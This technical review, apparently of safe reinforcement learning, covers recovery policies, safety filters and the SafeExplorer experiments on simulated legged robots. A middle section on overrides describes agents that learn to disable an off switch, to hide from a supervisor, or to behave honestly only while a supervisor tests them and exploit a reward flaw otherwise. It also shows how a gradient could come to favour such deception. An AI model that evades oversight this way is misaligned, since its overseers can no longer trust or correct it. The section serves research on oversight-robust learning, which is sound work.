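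The shape of the schedule also mattered on the Ant. In a separate comparison with a wider maximum radius, linear and logarithmic growth gave similar results, with about 1,100 falls each. Growing the region in four jumps led to 5,796 falls and roughly half the return. A plausible reason is that a large jump exposes the main policy to many unfamiliar states at once.

### Agents that ignore, avoid or exploit overrides

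Relying on a recovery policy is one of several ways an agent can respond to overrides. An agent *ignores* overrides if it learns the same policy it would have learned without them, *avoids* them if it learns to prevent them, and *exploits* them if it learns to trigger them for the reward that follows.

The gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ can lead to either avoidance or exploitation, depending on the rewards. In the two-state example it leads to exploitation, but it would lead to avoidance if recovery earned nothing. Avoidance is desirable if the robot learns to keep its balance, but not if it learns to disable its off switch.

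Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for algorithms that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They describe an interruption by a rule for when it may start, a probability that it then happens, and a policy that temporarily replaces the agent's own. They treat it as a change to the policy instead of an event in the environment, so that it doesn't become part of the task. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if it still converges to the behaviour that would be best if no interruptions occurred. Interruptions may still influence the agent before it converges.

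They prove that Q-learning already has this property, and that a small change gives it to Sarsa, another algorithm that learns action values. The difference lies in how each algorithm values the next state $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{next}}),$$

where $a'_{\text{next}}$ is the next action executed. Suppose the agent's best action at $s'$ earns 10, but a supervisor usually interrupts and makes it take an action that earns 0. Q-learning uses the 10, provided the agent sometimes gets to take its own action. Sarsa mostly uses the 0, so it learns to stay away from $s'$. The modified version of Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy for the update, even if the supervisor executes something else.

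The proof for Q-learning, like the later theorem of Langlois and Everitt, requires every action to keep occurring in every state, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who always interrupts in some state. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out a further difficulty with several learning agents, because each may learn from what happens to the others to avoid interruptions.

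### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt generalise interruptions to a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary decision process plus a function $P_A(a|\pi,s)$, the probability of executing action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can depend on the whole policy, whereas the shields discussed earlier depend only on the current state and the proposed action. It can therefore represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network or tests it in simulation before letting it act.

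They identify two ways for an agent to get around an override. It can steer towards states where overrides are weaker, for example by hiding from the supervisor, or it can change its policy so that the override doesn't trigger. An algorithm that directly maximises total reward has an incentive to do both. Q-learning from executed actions and "virtual" Sarsa, their version of the modified Sarsa above, have neither incentive. Ordinary, or "empirical", Sarsa has only the first incentive, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores the one that may apply to its current action.

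Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy. These results therefore contradict a common explanation that on-policy algorithms adapt to overrides and off-policy ones ignore them.

One of their experiments tests all of this in a tiny environment. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. The last column shows the average undiscounted return calculated from these rules.

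| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs. An agent that always chose the real task and worked honestly would get an average return of 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents, despite their low returns, because the supervisor can tell from their repeated failures that the reward has a flaw.

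The experiments didn't include a policy gradient, but we can work out what one would do. Suppose the program scores the actions the agent proposes in its episodes, as it would with a post-shield. Exploiting earns more reward than honest work in the simulation, so the agent becomes more likely to exploit. The supervisor then aborts more real tasks, and the agent learns to choose the simulation, as it does with empirical Sarsa. The gradient is biased for $J_{\text{mix}}$ because the supervisor's decision depends on $\theta$ through an action that the program doesn't score.

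In this environment, the agent does not learn to deceive because the program leaves out the score for the action from the supervisor's test. If the program included that score, weighted by the return of the real task, the gradient would be unbiased for $J_{\text{mix}}$. It would favour honest behaviour in the simulation, because that leads to a reward of 3 instead of $-3$ in the real task. The agent would then learn the same deceptive policy as the evolution strategies.

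Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable either. No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch and whisky experiments described earlier. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch, while Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of agency, notes that an agent generally does worse in such problems if it ignores what it knows about how overrides work.

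With Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, a designer can store executed actions for overrides the agent should ignore, such as the off switch, and proposed actions for those it should account for, such as the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that storing proposed actions works only if the override depends on nothing about the policy beyond its action probabilities in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who tests the policy in other states.

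### The case for a permanent shield

If the shield stays on after training, as Daneshmand and colleagues expect of their recovery policies, $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the return the system will receive, and relying on the shield is no longer a mistake in itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a permissive enough filter need not reduce performance, which strengthens the case for keeping the shield on.

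The proof requires the ideal filter described earlier, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states that can be kept safe, and always keeps it inside. If every episode starts there, the filter never changes over time, and the rewards are bounded, three results follow:

- No violation occurs during training, whatever algorithm chooses the actions.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems of this kind also converges with the filter on.
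- If a learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return with the filter on, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best return any safe policy can earn.

The filter turns every policy into a safe one, so no policy can earn more with the filter than the best safe policy does. The filter also leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same return with it. The optimal return with the filter therefore equals the optimal return among safe policies.

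This guarantee holds only while the filter is on. In the cart example, a policy trained without a penalty for corrections could always propose 0.7 and still be optimal with the filter. Without the filter, that policy would drive the cart into the wall at that speed.

The theorem doesn't cover the legged robots, because their recovery policies override safe actions as well as unsafe ones, and sometimes fail. A main policy that maximises $J_{\text{mix}}$ could therefore earn less reward than the best safe policy. The convergence result also helps little with neural networks, since most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms have no convergence guarantee to carry over.

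The paper's experiments used approximate filters on a simulated car, with five seeds per method. In one task the car drove to a goal past obstacles, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback controller, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely.

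The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The neural filter had some, but fewer than either of two methods trained without a filter. Both filters led to returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods within the same training budget. On the circling task, training with the simulating filter was faster and reached a clearly higher return, probably because the filter kept the car from wasting time on crashes. However, this filter needs an accurate simulator at every step, and a physical car may not have one.

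A permanent shield can also break. Suppose the recovery policy in the two-state example fails to engage with probability $f$ each time the agent reaches $s_2$. The expected return is then

$$J_f=1+p-12f\,p^2,$$

which equals $J_{\text{mix}}$ at $f=0$ and $J$ at $f=1$. A policy trained on $J_{\text{mix}}$ always goes to $s_2$ and earns $2-12f$. This beats always playing "slow" only if recovery fails less than one time in twelve. At $f=0.1$ it earns 0.8, while the best policy for $J_f$ plays "fast" about 42% of the time and earns 1.21. An engineer with a good estimate of $f$ could simulate failures at that rate during training, and so optimise the return the system will earn with an imperfect shield.

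## Experiments: what an unbiased gradient gains

The masked gradient is unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ for any recovery policy, but that doesn't guarantee that a robot will learn faster or fall less. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this in simulation, where robots trained with their full method, SafeExplorer, fell far less than those trained with PPO. But all three robots earned less reward with masking alone than with a biased estimator, and most of the improvement seems to come from having a recovery policy and imitating its successes. The mask is still necessary, since training collapsed when they removed it completely.

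### The main comparison

The study trained HalfCheetah and the Ant for 8 million steps and the Go1 for 16 million, with ten random seeds per method. Each robot had its own recovery policy, a SAC network trained in advance and then frozen. There were five baselines:

- **PPO** had no recovery policy.
- **The Recovery RL port** was PPO with SafeExplorer's trigger and recovery policy. It stored the proposed action at recovery steps.
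- **The Safe Legged port** did the same, but also subtracted 1 from the reward at each recovery step. The penalty comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022).
- **PPO-Lagrangian** had no recovery policy, but had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. It penalises falls and raises the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit.
- **Constrained policy optimisation (CPO)** had the same limit. It keeps each policy update small and chooses one that it predicts will satisfy the limit.

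| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL port | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Safe Legged port | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO had 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (95% interval 148 to 491), 43 times as many on the Ant (27 to 79) and 21 times as many on the Go1 (18 to 25). The first version of the paper, from July 2026, used five seeds and reported ratios of 233, 48 and 26, so doubling the number of seeds changed little. No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026.

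The reward results are more mixed. With the recovery policy still available, SafeExplorer earned 3,855 on HalfCheetah and 5,509 on the Go1. In the earlier five-seed runs, SafeExplorer earned 3,581 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,246 for PPO, and 5,594 on the Go1, compared with 3,347 for PPO. The Safe Legged port earned slightly more than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, but the difference is within the noise.

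Daneshmand and colleagues also set a reward threshold for success on each robot. SafeExplorer reached it on every seed on the Ant and the Go1. No baseline reached it on any Ant seed or on more than half of the Go1 seeds. They chose those two thresholds themselves, but the gaps are wide enough that a somewhat different choice wouldn't matter. For HalfCheetah they borrowed a score of 4,800 from the standard version of the task, in which falls don't end the episode. SafeExplorer reached it on three of ten seeds and the Safe Legged port on five.

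Both constrained methods met their limit on HalfCheetah and exceeded it on the other robots. On the Go1, CPO ended training with 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its limit. The researchers' claim that this isn't a tuning problem is too confident, because they ran both methods with a software library's default settings and a single limit on falls. They did try limiting steps outside the safe region instead. On the Ant, both methods met that limit, but the robot still fell at least 8,000 times with each.

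### Counting the falls from pretraining

The recovery policies also fell while they were learning to recover. Adding those falls to SafeExplorer's total shrinks its advantage over PPO:

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while pretraining the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction, ignoring pretraining | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction, one run bears the whole cost | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |
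| Reduction, 40 runs share the cost | 200× | 29× | 18× |

The study used each recovery policy in 40 runs. An engineer who needs one walking policy for one robot would be closer to the third row, while a laboratory that keeps retraining the same robot for new tasks could approach the fourth. Pretraining can also take place in a simulator or a padded rig, where falls do little damage, although a recovery policy trained in a simulator may work less well on the real robot.

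The constrained methods need no pretraining, so counting falls during pretraining changes SafeExplorer's comparison with them even more. On the Ant, SafeExplorer's total becomes 18,589 falls, compared with 838 for CPO and 3,586 for PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, it becomes 183, compared with 17 for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. The Go1 is the only robot on which SafeExplorer still has fewer falls than both methods, though it earned more reward than either on all three robots.

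Pretraining also gives SafeExplorer 3 to 10 million extra steps of training, depending on the robot. This probably doesn't explain its higher reward on the Ant, because in a separate experiment PPO's reward there was still only 223 after 16 million steps instead of 8 million.

### Adding one component at a time

To find out which part of SafeExplorer was responsible, the researchers started with a biased estimator, "Unmasked PG", and added components in order. Every version used the same recovery policy and widening safe region.

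| Version | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked PG | 4,884 | 165 | 1,364 | 4,505 | 6,004 | 2,844 |
| Masking, learned critic | 1,982 | 306 | 222 | 50,011 | 4,374 | 972 |
| Masking, analytic value | 3,870 | 73 | 174 | 35,481 | 4,473 | 926 |
| SafeExplorer (adds imitation) | 3,855 | 15 | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

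Masking alone reduced reward on every robot. It increased falls on HalfCheetah and the Ant, and reduced them only on the Go1. If we had only the first two rows, we would advise against the unbiased gradient.

The full method beat Unmasked PG mainly on falls, with 11, 5 and 3 times fewer on the three robots. It earned about twice as much reward on the Ant but less on HalfCheetah and the Go1. Unmasked PG had about 24, 8 and 6 times fewer falls than PPO, so a recovery policy can prevent many falls without the formal correction.

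The two middle rows use five seeds and the other two use ten, which affects the apparent benefit of the analytic value. On HalfCheetah, the analytic value appears to add almost 1,900 to the reward, but the same version earned 2,608 with ten seeds instead of the 3,870 it earned with five.

The evidence that imitation helps is stronger. In a further ten-seed experiment, masking plus imitation with an ordinary learned critic earned a reward of 4,278 with 72 falls on HalfCheetah, 2,866 with 662 falls on the Ant, and 5,049 with 626 falls on the Go1. Its Ant results are close to the full method's, whereas both versions without imitation failed on that robot. On the Go1, the analytic value may still add some reward.

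Comparing one Ant run with imitation to one without suggests how imitation helps. The main policy left the safe region 16,366 times with imitation and 35,150 times without it. The recovery policy saved the robot after 91.3% of the exits with imitation, but only 70.4% without it. So with imitation, the main policy needed rescuing less often and entered states that were easier to recover from. Other seeds could give different results.

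### Why removing the mask can be harmless or disastrous

The researchers also took the masked versions with one added component and deleted only the mask. Training then collapsed:

| Component | Mask | HalfCheetah reward | Ant reward | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic value | On | 2,608 | 460 | 4,641 | 1,436 |
| Analytic value | Off | −552 | 382 | 193 | 117,340 |
| Imitation | On | 4,278 | 2,866 | 5,049 | 626 |
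| Imitation | Off | −233 | 395 | 86 | 102,435 |

With the analytic value and no mask, nine of the ten HalfCheetah seeds ended with negative reward. With imitation and no mask, six did. On the Ant, the analytic value failed with or without the mask, so that pair tells us little. (Falls are a poor measure on HalfCheetah here, because a collapsed policy may barely move and so have little chance to fall.)

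The unmasked estimator did well in the previous table but not here because "unmasked" refers to two different programs. Both store the recovery policy's executed action, but they store different old log-probabilities for PPO's ratio.

Unmasked PG stores the log-probability of the action the main policy *proposed*. This creates the mismatched pair described earlier, which works almost like a mask. For example, if one joint's proposed action is 1 standard deviation from the policy's mean and its recovery action is 20 standard deviations from that mean, the ratio is $e^{-199.5}\approx10^{-87}$.

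The versions that collapsed store the log-probability of the *executed* action, so their ratios start at 1 and can later grow very large at steps with a negative advantage. The analytic value may bring the average advantage at recovery steps close to zero, but it can't prevent this growth, because individual advantages are still negative whenever the robot does worse than predicted after re-entering the safe region.

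The ladder therefore compares masking with something already close to masking. A difference in critic training may be one reason Unmasked PG did so much better. The version with masking and a learned critic didn't train that critic on recovery steps. If Unmasked PG trained its critic on every step, as ordinary PPO does, it would have had better value estimates for the same safe actions.

The mismatched pair may also lead the main policy to imitate the recovery policy by accident. Where the main policy already behaves somewhat like the recovery policy, the ratio isn't negligible. A positive advantage then makes the recovery action more likely, while the clip removes the gradient for a negative advantage when the ratio is below 0.8. The main policy would copy only the recovery actions that turned out well, much as SafeExplorer's imitation loss does deliberately. This could matter most on the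 Ant, where the two policies start out more alike. The study doesn't test either explanation directly.

The second table is the better test of the mask, because the two versions in each pair differ only in the mask. But it mostly shows that PPO becomes unstable when it reuses recovery actions over many updates, and it doesn't show how much damage the bias itself would do. Making a single update from each batch could measure that damage, because every ratio would stay at 1 and any difference between the masked and unmasked versions would come from the scores.

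### Why the Recovery RL port did badly

With a state trigger, the scores of the proposed actions average to zero, as shown earlier, so storing those actions does not bias the Recovery RL port, although Daneshmand and colleagues say it does. Something else must explain the port's poor results.

The Ant experiments support this. The port earned 76 with 51,987 falls. Masking with a learned critic removes the suspect scores, yet it earned only 222 with 50,011 falls. If those scores had been the main problem, removing them should have made more difference.

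Noise is one possible cause. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of steps are recovery steps, and the score times the advantage has variance $\sigma^2$ at every step. Let $g$ be its mean at safe steps. Treating the $B$ steps in a batch as independent, we get:

| | Mean of the estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring proposals at every step | $(1-\alpha)g$ | $\sigma^2/B$ |
| Masking recovery steps | $g$ | $\sigma^2/\big((1-\alpha)B\big)$ |

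Comparing the squared mean with the variance shows that scoring proposals takes $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as much data to get an equally reliable gradient direction. SafeExplorer's average recovery rate on the Ant was 27.6%, which would mean only 1.4 times as much data. But the rate can be far higher for a policy that isn't learning, and at 95%, scoring proposals would take 20 times as much.

Critic error may also explain part of the port's trouble on HalfCheetah. The port uses a learned critic during recoveries, where a bad prediction can reverse the sign of the last safe action's advantage. Critic error can't fully explain the trouble on the Ant, because masking also failed there with the analytic value, while adding imitation worked even with a learned critic. The port's biggest problem on the Ant was probably that the main policy wasn't trained to act outside the safe region before the region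 expanded.

On the Go1, the port looks worse than masking, with 1,753 falls compared with 972. Lower noise or differences in how the two versions train their critics could explain some of that gap.

Tuning helped the ports in some cases. Doubling the maximum size of the safe region on HalfCheetah raised the Recovery RL port's reward from about 1,500 to 3,544. That fits both explanations, since a larger region means fewer recovery steps. On the Go1, tripling the Safe Legged port's penalty cut its falls from 4,573 to 2,314 and raised its reward from 1,977 to 2,513. But no setting worked on the Ant, where the best port fell 15,628 times and had a reward of 103. On the Go1, none of the 59 tuned runs matched the reward of SafeExplorer's worst seed.

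The ports also leave out important parts of the methods they are named after, including Recovery RL's safety critic and the robot model that triggers recovery in the legged-locomotion method. The experiments therefore test two ways of recording recovery data in PPO, and provide little evidence of how the published methods would have performed.

### Walker2d: when recovery makes things worse

Walker2D, the simulated two-legged walker, is harder to protect from falls. Under PPO it fell about once every 210 steps, and the researchers' first attempts to add a recovery policy barely helped.

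In the researchers' first set of runs, the walker often fell because the trigger for the recovery policy failed to fire. The trigger measured distance from upright standing by combining height in metres with tilt in radians. A walker that collapsed straight down never got further than about 0.55 by this measure, so once the safe region had grown past that size, such a collapse no longer activated the recovery policy. In 61% of the falls in these runs, the trigger never fired during the episode. The researchers then divided height and tilt by the amounts that count as a fall, so that either kind of fall happens at a distance of about 1.

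They also tested the recovery policies before using them. They collected 200 states from which an unassisted walker was nearly certain to fall, and counted how often each recovery policy saved it. With the improved trigger and a small safe region, the results over ten seeds were:

| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves 97% of doomed states | 9,634 | 636 |
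| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls by a factor of 3.94 but reduced reward by a quarter. Counting its 1,027 falls during pretraining lowers that factor to about 3.6. The two weaker policies roughly tripled the number of falls and prevented almost all learning.

The recovery policy saves 72% of walkers that would otherwise fall, but it still does a lot of harm. The main policy repeatedly leaves a small safe region, and the walker faces the 28% risk of falling each time. The main policy also hands over control in states it might have survived alone. With this recovery policy, the walker fell about once every 67 steps.

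An unbiased estimate of $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ can't make up for a recovery policy that keeps the mixed policy from walking. On this walker, the share of doomed states a recovery policy must save to be usable is somewhere between 72% and 97%, and these results don't narrow the range further. A high save rate isn't enough on its own, because the best recovery policy also saved at least 96% of doomed states when tested in the runs where the faulty trigger left it idle.

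### No tests on a physical robot

SafeExplorer has run only in simulation. Excluding pretraining, its training would take about 111 hours of robot time on HalfCheetah or the Ant and 44 hours on the Go1. The Go1's 830 falls would average about 19 an hour.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* includes hardware experiments in which a four-legged robot practised an efficient gait, a narrow "catwalk" and balancing on two legs. It fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes, or less than 2.6 times an hour. The tasks and training methods differ too much to compare this rate fairly with that of the Safe Legged port on the simulated Go1. The port also replaced the original model-based trigger, which the physical robot used, so the port's 5,410 falls are weak evidence against the original method.
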